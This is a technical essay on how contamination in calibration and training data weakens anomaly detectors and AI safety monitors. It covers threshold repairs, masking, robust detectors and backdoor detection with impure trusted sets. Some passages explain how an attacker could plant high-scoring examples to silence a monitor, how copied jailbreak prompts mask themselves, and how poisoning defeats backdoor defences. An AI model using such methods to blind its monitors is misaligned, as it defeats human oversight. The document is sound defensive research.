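Deleting the top of the ranking also removes negatives that keep the threshold high enough. If a developer deletes the top share r and then sets the threshold to flag a share α of the remainder, that threshold flags about α + r of the original set instead of α.

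In one of their image datasets, the calibration sets had 3,000 images, 30 of them positives. With a budget of 1%, the detector found 19% of positives, so the 30 highest scores belonged to about six positives and 24 negatives. Naive-Trim deleted all 30, which moved the threshold from the 30th highest score to about the 59th. The false positive rate rose to 1.7%, even though the researchers had given the method the correct number of positives. Naive-Trim is accurate only if nearly all the positives score higher than nearly all the negatives.

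Practitioners still use this repair. The system in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the top 2% of its calibration scores, on the grounds that anomalies in city traffic rarely exceed 2%. The paper gives an upper bound of α + 0.04 on the resulting error rate. That might be tolerable with a budget of 5%, but with a budget of 0.1% it would permit 41 times the intended rate of false alarms. At that lower budget, trimming 2% from a calibration set with no anomalies would produce a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

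Trimming by some other measure of oddness may not lower the contamination rate. In *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026), a tenth of the calibration data came from a different source. Three standard outlier detectors, run without labels, each kept about 95% of the clean examples and about 95% of the contaminating ones, so the contamination rate stayed at almost exactly 10%.

In that experiment, even removing exactly the contaminating examples made little difference. The task was to produce sets of labels that contain the correct label 90% of the time, and the sets did so with or without the contaminating examples. Contamination matters when the contaminating examples score differently from the rest, as positives do if a monitor works.

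### Spending fifty labels

The other two repairs rely on a person to label a limited number of examples, m. For Small-Clean, the developer labels m randomly chosen examples and calibrates only on the negatives among them. The resulting calibration set is clean but too small for a low false-alarm budget. With 50 negatives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so at a budget of 1% the monitor never raises an alarm, however extreme the score. A budget of 1% needs at least 99 clean examples, and a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999.

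At a budget of 2%, the test needs at least 49 negatives to raise an alarm. But if 5% of the data are positives, a random sample of 50 has a 72% chance of containing at least two of them, which leaves 48 negatives or fewer and again makes an alarm impossible.

Label-Trim spends the same labels where they affect the threshold:

1. Score the calibration set and sort it.
2. Label the m examples with the highest scores.
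3. Delete those that turn out to be positives. Keep all the labelled negatives and everything that nobody has labelled.
4. Calculate p-values from the remaining examples with the usual formula.

In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, a developer would label the top ten and delete the three positives among them, which undoes the rise in the threshold. The positive at rank 400 stays in the set and does no harm. Reading the ten conversations takes about 20 minutes.

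Bashari and colleagues prove that this procedure is approximately valid if m ≤ α(n + 1). Their Theorem 3.1 has almost the same form as the lemma:

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α + 1/(n₀ + 1) − E[n₁′/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F₁′(Q′))].

Here n₁′ is the number of positives that remain after cleaning, and F₁′ and Q′ refer to the cleaned set. The extra 1/(n₀ + 1) is needed because looking at only some of the labels disturbs the symmetry between old and new examples. If positives remain and still score high, the last term keeps the false positive rate below the budget, as in the lemma.

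The condition on m limits labelling to the top share α of the ranking, which is ten conversations in a set of 10,000 with a budget of α = 0.1%. This limit is restrictive because deleting positives lowers the threshold into a part of the ranking where nobody has read the conversations.

The simpler limit derived above holds for any number of labels. If the labels are correct, Label-Trim never deletes a negative, so its false positive rate can't exceed α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). That would explain why the method stayed within its false positive budget in the experiments even when the researchers used more labels than the theorem allows.

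### What the repairs achieved

Bashari and colleagues compared the methods on nine public datasets. Three contain tabular data on shuttles, credit-card transactions and network connections. The other six contain images, where the negatives are photographs from one collection and the positives are pictures from another, such as handwritten digits or textures. The researchers randomly split each dataset 100 times into training, calibration and test sets, with the same contamination rate in the training and calibration sets. Label-Trim and Small-Clean each had 50 labels. As a benchmark, the researchers also calibrated on the negatives alone, which in practice would require labelling everything.

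The table shows averages over the six image datasets at a budget of 1%. Each cell shows the detection rate relative to that of the untreated contaminated set, followed by the false positive rate.

| Calibration set | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, untreated | 1.00; 0.8% | 1.00; 0.5% | 1.00; 0.4% |
| Negatives only | 1.17; 1.0% | 1.55; 1.0% | 1.96; 0.9% |
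| Naive-Trim | 1.66; 1.7% | 2.79; 2.7% | 4.16; 3.6% |
| Small-Clean | 0; 0% | 0; 0% | 0; 0% |
| Label-Trim | 1.17; 1.0% | 1.52; 1.0% | 1.79; 0.8% |

Naive-Trim has the most detections only because it raises many more alarms. A developer who could accept a false positive rate of 3.6% could choose a larger budget instead.

None of these detectors was strong in absolute terms. Averaged over the six datasets, detectors calibrated on the untreated set found 21% of positives at 1% contamination, 16% at 3% and 12% at 5%. With a clean calibration set, they would have found about 25%, 25% and 24%, so 5% contamination halved the detection rate. On the digits dataset, the detector would have found 33% of positives with the clean set, which is above the α/ε ceiling for contaminated data, here 20%.

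The steady results on clean calibration sets also show that the loss came from the threshold, not the score. The image detector uses a pretrained network, and the contaminated training data only set a cut-off within it. But on the shuttle data, the detector learned what is normal from the contaminated set. Its ranking worsened as contamination rose, so fewer of the positives were among the 50 examples that the researchers labelled.

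Fifty labels were enough in some cases and not in others because the number needed rises with contamination. With a budget of 1% and about 2,900 negatives, the clean threshold lies at about the 29th highest negative. Labelling from the top down to that point covers those 29 negatives and every positive ranked among them. At 1% contamination there are about seven such positives, so about 36 labels are enough, and Label-Trim matches the clean set exactly. At 3% there are about 23, so about 52 labels are needed, and the method falls just short. At 5% the total is about 64.

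By the same count, a developer can read from the highest score down and stop once the number of negatives found equals the number of alarms the budget allows. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, with 1% contamination and a budget of 0.1%, a developer with a calibration set of 10,000 would have to read about 82 positives and ten negatives to restore the lost detections, which takes about three hours. A lower budget shortens the reading because fewer negatives determine the threshold.

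The need for repair also depends on the budget. When Bashari and colleagues raised it to 3%, a test calibrated on clean data would have detected only 1.06, 1.24 and 1.45 times as many outliers as one calibrated on contaminated data at the three contamination rates.

Averages can make a small calibration set look better than it is. On the network connections, Small-Clean with 55 or more labels detected more on average than the clean benchmark did, because its false positive rate varied widely between random splits. A developer calibrates only once and might get a bad split.

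### Errors in the labels

All of this assumes that readers can recognise positives. If they miss a disguised request, it stays in the set and the threshold remains too high. If they delete a negative by mistake, they repeat Naive-Trim's error on a small scale and set the threshold too low. With a budget of ten alarms, three such deletions near the top of the ranking would raise the false positive rate from about 0.10% to 0.13%.

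*Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a related method, which selects candidates whose unseen outcome probably exceeds a cut-off while limiting the expected share of wrong selections. The experiment added random errors to the outcomes of 1,000 calibration examples. When the errors pushed the outcomes down, the method lost much of its power to find good candidates. When they pushed the outcomes up, the share of wrong selections rose well above the limit. Upward errors lift some poor calibration examples over the cut-off, so the method leaves them out of the poor group it compares new candidates with. Even errors that averaged zero reduced its power by more than 20%.

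### A small clean set beside a large contaminated one

Many developers already have a few hundred carefully checked examples and no budget for more. Bashari and colleagues leave open how to use such a set to clean a larger one safely. They suggest calibrating a detector on the clean examples and deleting what it flags in the larger set, while accounting for the negatives it flags by mistake. They expect that such a method would be hard to prove valid.

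A less ambitious use of the clean set is to test whether the large one is contaminated at all. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) presents such tests for organisations that obtain data from others, such as a hospital that needs more X-rays of a rare disease. The organisation calculates a p-value for each example in a supplier's batch, using its own clean data for calibration. In one version of the test, it then counts the p-values above a cut-off. If the cut-off is one half, about half of the p-values in a clean batch should be above it. If too few are, too many examples look unusual, and the test uses the shortfall as evidence that contamination exceeds a chosen level.

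The tests limit how often a buyer wrongly rejects a good supplier. Passing them doesn't show that a supplier is clean, and they are unlikely to detect contamination at the rates that matter for safety monitors. In a clean batch of 10,000, about 5,000 p-values exceed one half, with a standard deviation of at least 50. Contamination would have to reach about 2% to lower that count by two standard deviations. A rate of 0.1%, enough to fill a budget of 0.1%, would go unnoticed.

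*When More References Hurt* (2026) describes using a clean set to filter contaminated data for a system that looks for defects in steel. The system judges each small patch of an image by comparing it with a stored collection of normal patches. The method started with two clean images and took 51,200 further patches, 9.5% of them defective. It rejected the fifth that least resembled the clean ones, which removed 78% of the defective patches and reduced contamination to 2.6%. Deleting patches at random left the contamination rate unchanged.

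However, only 37% of the rejected patches were defective, and the method discarded 14% of all normal patches. That loss may be acceptable when the patches serve as reference data for the score, but it would be a serious problem when setting a threshold. If the discarded normal patches also had the highest scores, a threshold set on the remaining patches would flag at least 14% of normal patches.

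### Where "fails safe" comes from

The claim that a test fails safe when its calibration set is contaminated appears most clearly in particle physics. Physicists searching for a new particle look for an excess of unusual collisions in a narrow range of masses. They calibrate on the neighbouring ranges, called sidebands, which should contain only known processes. If the particle also leaves traces in the sidebands, the calibration set is contaminated.

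Araz and Spannowsky argue that contamination adds no false alarms if signal events tend to score higher than background events. Each score in the contaminated set can then be paired with a score from a clean set that is no higher. Replacing the clean scores with the contaminated ones can only increase the number of calibration scores at or above the test score, so every p-value stays the same or rises, and no new false alarm can appear. In their simulated example, a contamination rate of 5% reduced the false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 0.9%.

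They also measured how much leaked signal weakened detection in simulated collisions. They added signal events to the search window and leaked either 5% or 30% of that number into the sidebands on either side. Physicists express the strength of an excess in standard deviations and by convention claim a discovery at five. With the stronger of two signals, the excess fell from 7.4 standard deviations at the smaller leak to 4.9, just short of a discovery, at the larger. With the weaker signal, it fell from 4.6 to 3.8. The signal was about 1% as large as the background, so even the larger leak probably made up less than 1% of the events in the sidebands.

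Araz and Spannowsky name three exceptions to the rule: contamination by an adversary, leaked events with low scores, and contamination of the data used to train the score. They warn that the false positive rate can exceed α in each case. But if the calibration set is separate from the training data, the limit of about α/(1 − ε) still applies, so the excess is small. The greater danger of training the score on contaminated data is that it may rank events less well, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

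A far larger error came from a calibration set that was nearly clean but unrepresentative, because background events in the sidebands differ slightly from those in the search window. A threshold meant to flag 5% of background events flagged 8.7% of them. Enlarging the calibration set from 100 events to 380,000 made no difference. Across 62,000 events, the extra alarms looked like an excess of 46 standard deviations, almost all of it spurious.

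They corrected this by giving more weight to calibration events that resemble those in the search window. The false positive rate returned to 5.0%, but the typical p-value of a signal event roughly doubled, so the correction also reduced sensitivity. A developer who calibrates a monitor on one collection of user conversations and applies it to another faces the same kind of mismatch, which a guarantee against contamination does not cover.

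### Safe for false alarms

The term "fails safe" suits physicists because they most want to avoid announcing a particle that doesn't exist, and they can still find a real one in later data. But contamination causes missed detections, which are usually the more serious error for a monitor that looks for weapons requests or agents copying files.

The loss is also hard to notice. If later traffic resembles the calibration set, the share of examples that raise an alarm stays at about α, whether the set contained no positives or hundreds. Measuring the false positive rate doesn't expose the problem either, because contamination pushes that rate below α. Only a test on known positives would reveal the loss, and those positives would have to resemble those in later traffic.

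An attacker could exploit this without violating the guarantee. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on 10,000 conversations with a budget of 0.1%, and the attacker plants ten conversations with extremely high scores among them. Every later conversation that scores lower than all ten then has at least ten calibration examples above it, so its p-value exceeds the budget and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. The monitor's false positive rate is close to zero.

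## Anomaly detectors that learn normal behaviour from unlabelled data

Label-Trim and similar repairs can lower a threshold that contamination has raised, but they don't change how the monitor ranks examples. They can't help if the monitor learned to treat the target behaviour as normal because the data used to train its scoring contained similar positives.

Anomaly detectors are especially vulnerable to this problem because they learn from unlabelled data, which may contain the behaviour they should detect. Developers like that these detectors need no examples of the behaviour and might catch an attack nobody has thought of.

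### Masking

A simple detector scores a value by its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and raises an alarm when the score is above three. Suppose it learns from ten values, the numbers 1 to 9 and one million. The million pulls the mean up to about 100,000 and the standard deviation up to about 316,000, so it scores only 2.85 and the detector raises no alarm. A billion in its place would also score about 2.85.

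This happens because an outlier inflates the standard deviation that the rule divides by. Let one of n values lie a distance d from the mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −d, and their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1). All the squares together come to at least d²n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the sample variance, so the standard deviation is at least d√n/(n − 1), and

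d / (standard deviation) ≤ (n − 1)/√n.

With ten values the limit is 9/√10, or 2.85, so the three-standard-deviation rule can never raise an alarm. With eleven values the limit is 3.02, so an alarm is just possible.

More data solve the problem for a single outlier but not for a fixed share of them. If a share ε of a large sample has the same extreme value, those points lie at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean. At a contamination rate of 10% this limit is three, so the rule misses all of them regardless of sample size. At 0.01% the limit is 100, so the rule can still flag the outliers, but they can distort the threshold. For example, one score of 1,000 among 10,000 scores with a standard deviation of 1 raises the standard deviation to about 10 and the threshold from 3 to about 30. The same score would move a threshold set by rank by only one place.

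Nearest-neighbour detectors fail more abruptly. They score a new example by its distance from the most similar example in the reference data. One copy of a positive in that data gives every later duplicate a distance of zero, the lowest possible score, even if every other example is clean. A jailbreak prompt that users copy from one another would produce such duplicates. If the detector instead measures the distance to the fifth-nearest example, it takes five copies to hide the attack. This helps against isolated positives but not against a popular prompt.

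Neural networks have a softer version of this memory. Wu, Zhao and Tian (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection*, analyse detectors that learn by adjusting their parameters in small steps to lower the scores of the training examples. The final score of an input x is then approximately

(score before training) + Σ K(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The term K(x, xᵢ) is negative if the adjustments that lower the score of xᵢ also lower the score of x. Each positive in the training data thus lowers the scores of later inputs that the network processes in a similar way. Wu and colleagues also prove that the separation between normal and anomalous data shrinks as contamination grows, with a bound that is quadratic in the contamination rate. The proof assumes a network that fits its contaminated data perfectly, and the bound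 contains unspecified constants, so it doesn't reveal what a rate of one in 10,000 would cost.

Masking is hard to spot during calibration because masked positives score like negatives. The threshold and false positive rate both come out about right, even though the monitor misses the behaviour.

The same memory is a reason not to calibrate on the training data. In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026) tested PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector of manufacturing defects. PatchCore gave its training images lower scores than new normal images, so a threshold set on the training scores flagged many normal images. For their own detector, they kept a quarter of the normal images out of training and used those to set the threshold.

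### Swamping

Contamination can also cause the opposite failure, swamping, in which normal examples look anomalous. Suppose a detector records two unrelated features of each conversation, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among harmless conversations. The detector scores each conversation by its distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for how widely the data spread in each direction. With clean training data, an attack at (10, 10) has a distance of 14.1, and an unusual but harmless conversation at (−2, 2) has a distance of 2.8.

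If attacks at (10, 10) make up 10% of the training data, they move the centre to (1, 1) and stretch the estimated spread along the line that joins the two groups. The attacks now have a distance of 2.9, and the harmless conversation has a distance of 3.0. About 0.6% of harmless conversations rank above every attack, so at a flag rate of 0.5%, every alarm would be false. The same contamination causes both masking and swamping. Because a fixed flag rate keeps the number of alarms the same, someone would have to read the alarms to notice the problem.

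### Median, robust covariance and isolation forest

Statisticians have long dealt with masking by replacing the mean and standard deviation with measures that ignore extremes. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their own median. The modified z-score of a value s is

0.6745 · (s − median) / MAD,

and the usual rule raises an alarm above 3.5. The constant makes the result comparable with ordinary standard deviations when the data follow a normal distribution.

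For the numbers 1 to 9 and one million, the median is 5.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the million has a modified z-score of about 270,000. If the tenth value were only 20, its modified z-score would be 3.9, enough for an alarm, although it would lie just 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. Positives can't shift the median or the MAD arbitrarily far unless they make up half the data. However, the method scores each number separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

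Robust covariance extends the idea to several features. Its best-known form, the minimum covariance determinant, searches for the subset of at least half the examples that fits in the smallest ellipsoid, and calculates the centre and spread from that subset. This helps when the positives form a tight cluster apart from the normal data. In the two-feature example, the method would leave out the group at (10, 10), and the attacks would again be far from the centre. But it needs many more examples than features, which is a problem if the features are thousands of activations inside a language model. It also can't tell a cluster of attacks from a small group of harmless users. If 5% of users write in Finnish, the method may leave them out as contamination and then give all of them high scores.

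Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, separates examples with random cuts instead of estimating a centre. It takes a small random subsample and keeps cutting it, each time at a random point on a random feature, until every example is alone. An unusual example usually needs few cuts. The forest repeats this with many subsamples and bases each example's score on the average number of cuts.

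Near-identical attacks in a large dataset make one another harder to detect, because it takes many cuts to separate them. Small subsamples break up such groups. With the customary 256 examples and a contamination rate of 0.1%, 77% of subsamples contain no positive and fewer than 3% contain two or more. Most trees are therefore built without the near-duplicate that would cause a nearest-neighbour detector to miss an attack. Subsampling also leaves more space between positives and the normal examples around them, which reduces swamping. Isolation forest thus tolerates rare positives in its training data even if they are alike. At a contamination rate of 10%, however, each subsample contains about 26 positives, and any that are clustered still take many cuts to separate.

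### Latent Outlier Exposure

These remedies assume that the features are fixed. A deep detector learns its features from the same contaminated data, so the positives affect the features too. Developers can train it as if the data were clean, or remove the examples with the highest scores and continue training on the rest. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes keeping the suspected positives and using them as examples of anomalies.

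Latent Outlier Exposure (LOE) needs two losses, quantities that training tries to minimise. The normal loss Lₙ is small for examples the network scores as normal, and the anomaly loss Lₐ is small for those it scores as anomalous. In one simple detector, the network maps each example to a point, Lₙ is the squared distance d from that point to a fixed centre, and Lₐ is 1/d. Training moves an example towards the centre when it reduces Lₙ and away from the centre when it reduces Lₐ. Both losses use the same network, so training on suspected positives also changes how the network scores all other examples.

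If yᵢ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, training should minimise

Σ [(1 − yᵢ) · Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢ · Lₐ(xᵢ)].

Nobody knows the labels yᵢ, so the algorithm alternates between guessing them and updating the network:

1. Calculate Lₙ − Lₐ for every training example.
2. Mark the examples with the largest differences as anomalous. Their share of the data equals an assumed contamination rate, which the developer sets in advance.
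3. Adjust the network slightly to reduce the total loss, with these labels held fixed.
4. Return to step 1 and guess again.

With d = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 − 10 = −9.9, so an example near the centre is treated as normal. With d = 4, it is 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, so the example is likely to be marked. Neither step can increase the total loss if each uses the whole dataset and the adjustments are small enough, so the process settles at a local optimum, which may still contain wrong labels.

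This hard version can be overconfident, because training pushes a harmless example marked by mistake away from the centre, which makes the algorithm more likely to mark it again. The soft version gives each suspected example a label of 0.5, so that training minimises the average of its two losses. In the simple detector that average is (d + 1/d)/2, which is smallest at d = 1, so the soft version moves a suspected example to a moderate distance instead of pushing it out as far as possible.

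After training, the detector scores new examples with Lₙ alone. Qiu and colleagues dropped Lₐ at this stage because later anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

They tested LOE on images, video and 30 tabular datasets. The image data had a contamination rate of 10%. The video came from a camera above a footpath, and the anomalies were vehicles and other unusual sights. The table gives AUROC for one type of detector.

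| Training method | CIFAR-10 images | Fashion-MNIST images | Video, 10% contamination | Video, 20% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if the data were clean | 0.913 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| Removing suspects | 0.935 | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.749 |
| Hard LOE | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.823 | 0.596 |
| Soft LOE | 0.949 | 0.925 | 0.868 | 0.792 |

On clean images the same detector reached about 0.957 and 0.947, so LOE recovered most of the loss. On video, the hard version of LOE did worse than ignoring the contamination, and at 20% contamination it was only slightly above chance. On some tabular datasets, LOE did better with contaminated data than with clean data, presumably because the hidden anomalies helped the network learn where normal behaviour ends.

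That benefit may be smaller in practice. The tabular training sets contained no anomalies, so Qiu and colleagues made some by adding random noise to anomalies from the test set. They used a lot of noise to limit information leakage, but the anomalies they added were still related to those in the test set. The attacks a monitor has to detect may be quite unlike the ones in its training data.

LOE was also designed for far more contamination than a safety monitor is likely to face. The algorithm marks a fixed share of each mini-batch, the small group of examples used for one update, as anomalous. At a contamination rate of 0.01%, a mini-batch of 256 contains 0.026 positives on average. Rounding down to zero means ignoring the contamination, and rounding up to one means marking 39 times too many examples. Qiu and colleagues mention that the algorithm could avoid this rounding by storing guesses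 for the whole dataset, but it would still have to find the one positive in every 10,000 examples.

*An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) comes somewhat closer to that regime. Its method repeatedly reweights training examples by how normal they seem, and improved the AUROC of three detectors on datasets with contamination rates from 31.6% down to 0.1%.

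### Removing more than the true share

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data*, found that removing a share of the training examples 5 to 10 percentage points above the contamination rate worked better than removing a share equal to it. In a test with handwritten sixes as the normal class, removing 20% of the data instead of 10% raised AUROC from 0.928 to 0.936. The scores of normal and anomalous examples overlap, so a larger cut removes more of the anomalies. It also removes more normal examples, but plenty of similar ones remain.

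The same excess in a calibration set would raise the false positive rate, as it did with Naive-Trim. A developer can therefore filter the data used to train the score much more roughly than the calibration data.

Lee and colleagues' method, Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection (AAR), does not require an assumed contamination rate. For the first 15 rounds of training, it ignores every example whose modified z-score exceeds 3.5. After that, it also fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores in each mini-batch, one for normal examples and one for anomalies. It sets a second, lower cut-off where the curves cross, or 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the curve for normal examples if that is higher. Examples between the lower cut-off and the modified z-score limit keep a tenth of their weight, and those above the limit get no weight.

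The researchers tested AAR on two image datasets and thirty tabular ones, and report a gain of 0.041 AUROC over the best earlier method. That figure comes from just one comparison, on the tabular data at 20% contamination. With a detector called Deep SVDD, AAR averaged 0.713 and a method that estimates the contamination rate before training averaged 0.672. LOE came closer to AAR, at 0.686, even though it assumed a contamination rate of 10%, half the true one. With the other two detectors, AAR beat the runner-up by only 0.004.

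For rare behaviour, the results on clean images are a better guide than those at 20% contamination. AAR improved on ordinary training by 0.037 to 0.059 at 20% contamination, but on clean images its effect ranged from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.005. Its theoretical justification is also weaker when the behaviour is rare. The criterion for choosing a cut-off compares the share of normal loss that remains with the share of anomalous loss that remains, so the anomalies as a group count as much as all the normal data, however few there are. If one example in 10,000 were anomalous, the developer would lose many useful examples to remove a few anomalies.

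A few labelled anomalies can help if they resemble the ones hidden in the training data. Wu and colleagues trained detectors to give the contaminated data low anomaly scores and a small, heavily weighted set of labelled anomalies high ones. On heartbeat recordings with about 4% contamination, adding 20 labelled anomalies raised the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects both how many anomalies are caught and how many alarms are true, from 0.867 to 0.980. The researchers warn that labelled anomalies that resemble normal data would cause false alarms.

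### A comparison on machine-health data

In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods, not including LOE, on data from trucks, computer servers, ship engines and bearings. They also raised the contamination rate step by step on the truck and server data. The table shows how each method's AUPRC changed relative to its result at the lowest rate.

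| Method | Trucks, from 1.7% to 25% | Servers, from 4.5% to 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | −30% | −27% |
| One-class support vector machine | −52% | −38% |
| Robust autoencoder | −60% | −32% |
| Isolation forest | −6% | −33% |
| Repeated removal of suspects | +7% | −23% |

An autoencoder compresses an example, reconstructs it, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The robust version tries to separate outliers from the part of the data it reconstructs, but it lost more performance than the ordinary version on both datasets. Isolation forest lost little on the truck data but more than the autoencoder on the server data. It also started from a lower level on the truck data. In a separate test on that data, its AUPRC was 0.37, compared with 0.41 for the autoencoder and 0.51 for repeated removal.

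Some of these losses may come from smaller training sets rather than from contamination. Donné and colleagues raised the contamination rate by deleting normal examples, so at the highest rate in the table the truck detectors had about a twentieth of their original normal data, and the server detectors about an eighth.

The arrangement of the anomalies seems to matter as well as their number. The autoencoder tended to lose more performance on server machines whose anomalies were scattered than on those whose anomalies were close together, though scatter explained only 16% of the variation. *RoSAS* (2023), a study of detectors that learn from a few labelled anomalies, suggests nearly the reverse. On several datasets, most detectors stayed stable as contamination rose towards 8%, perhaps because the added anomalies were isolated points that are easy to filter out.

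Each explanation could hold for some detectors. An isolated positive has little effect on a method that relies on several similar neighbours, whereas scattered positives could widen the range of data an autoencoder treats as normal in many directions. Donné and colleagues also point out that their measure doesn't account for how close the anomalies are to normal data, which may matter more. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from the contamination rate alone.

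### The same rate in training and in the threshold

LOE and many similar methods require the developer to specify the contamination rate, which is usually unknown. A wrong value seems to do little harm in training. Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, found that giving such methods wrong rates on six benchmark datasets did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that an error of five percentage points lowered hard LOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.4 points. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that an overestimate does little harm because it removes anomalies that a smaller cut would have missed, along with some normal examples that the detector doesn't need.

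Many developers also use the contamination rate to set the threshold, so that the share of flagged examples equals that rate. *Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2022) describes this common practice. An error in the rate changes the number of alarms by the same factor but leaves AUROC unchanged. Suppose a million conversations include 100 positives. Setting the rate correctly, at 0.01%, produces 100 alarms, while setting it at 1% produces 10,000. At 0.001%, the monitor raises only ten alarms and misses at least 90 positives.

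Even when the true rate of positives is known, flagging that share of the data is only one possible choice of threshold. When the number of alarms equals the number of positives, the detector raises exactly one false alarm for every positive it misses. A developer who would accept ten false alarms to catch one more attack should flag a larger share.

An error of five percentage points also matters more when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate is 10%, the setting will be between 5% and 15%. If the true rate is 0.01%, the setting could be anywhere from zero to about 5%, which would produce up to 50,000 alarms per million conversations.

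### Estimating the rate without labels

*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) presents a method for estimating the share of anomalies in unlabelled data. The method scores the dataset with several detectors, models the scores as a mixture of groups, and calculates a probability distribution for the share. On 22 datasets, these distributions were well calibrated, meaning the stated uncertainty matched the actual errors. Thresholds based on the average estimate also worked better than several alternatives.

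Any such estimate assumes that positives stand out in the scores and that little else does. It therefore misses masked positives, the examples that caused the problem, and counts harmless but unusual conversations as positives. Lee and colleagues report that estimators of this kind often do worse on images than on tabular data, and that they are less effective when scores overlap.

When positives are very rare, their scores may not form a distinct second group. Lee and colleagues fitted two bell curves to simulated scores with 1% contamination, and a threshold at the point where the curves crossed excluded many normal examples. With negligible contamination, the second curve may describe only the upper tail of the normal scores. If a dataset of 10,000 conversations contains a single positive, an estimator has almost no data on positives.

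A few labels don't help much at such rates either. *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023), a follow-up to LOE, estimated contamination from 40 labelled examples, and most estimates were accurate within their error bars for true rates between 1% and 45%. But if one conversation in 10,000 is positive, a random sample of 40 has only a 0.4% chance of including a positive one.

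Another approach borrows the rate from a related dataset where it is known. The method of Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, called TRADE, works as follows:

1. Set a threshold on the first dataset so that the known share of anomalies scores above it.
2. Take the scores below the threshold as those of normal examples, and record the shape of their distribution.
3. On the second dataset, find the threshold that gives the remaining scores the most similar shape.
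4. Use the share of scores above that threshold as the estimate.

The proof that TRADE converges to the right answer assumes that the distribution of normal scores has exactly the same shape in both datasets, which is a strong assumption for user conversations. In Karne's comparison, for instance, the harmless LMSYS prompts may have scored higher than the WildChat ones. TRADE would allow for a uniform stretching of the harmless scores, but it would count a longer upper tail as contamination.

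On 206 pairs of datasets, covering water use in shops, ice on wind turbines and attacks on connected devices, TRADE's estimates of the anomaly rate were off by an average of six percentage points, compared with 7.5 points when assuming the same rate in both datasets. That improvement is useful when anomalies make up a tenth of the data. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, an error of six points is 600 times the true rate, and a developer would do better to choose the threshold by the number of alarms that staff can read.

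## Backdoor detection when the trusted examples include triggered ones

A developer can build an anomaly detector from a small trusted set of examples, on which they believe the model behaves normally, instead of from unlabelled data. They then judge every other example by its resemblance to the trusted ones. Backdoor researchers usually assume that they have such a set, and a few have tested what happens when it includes triggered examples.

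A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into a model. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose. For example, an image classifier might label ordinary images correctly but call anything with a small checkerboard in the corner an aeroplane. Attackers usually create backdoors by poisoning, which means secretly adding altered examples to the training data. The model passes ordinary tests because the test data don't contain the trigger.

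Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produced by unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look fine. In the checkerboard example, the model can correctly answer "aeroplane" for a photograph of an aeroplane by using either the wings or the checkerboard. The detector should flag triggered inputs (the positives), and it needs no description of the trigger because the trusted set defines normal processing.

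Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain why backdoors serve as test cases for hidden misbehaviour. Researchers can't reliably obtain a model that has learned to deceive on its own, but they can build a backdoor and know exactly which inputs activate it. They can therefore count how many of those inputs a detector catches. They hope that detectors that find backdoors will also find hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

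### Five defences with an impure trusted set

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption of a clean trusted set on five published defences against poisoning. Each defence needs a set of clean examples, which they call a base set. They ran each one with a clean base set and then with a base set that included poisoned examples.

| Defence | Task | Poisoned examples in the base set | Measure | Clean set | Impure set |
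|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | recognise models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU | remove a backdoor from a model | 8 of 1,000 | attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | remove a backdoor from a model | 30 of 1,000 | attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | train on data with wrong labels | 20 of 100 | accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

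Attack success is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. It was 97.4% with no defence, so eight bad examples removed most of I-BAU's benefit. A single poisoned image ruined the Frequency Detector. MNTD's AUROC fell by almost 40%, to a level not far above chance.

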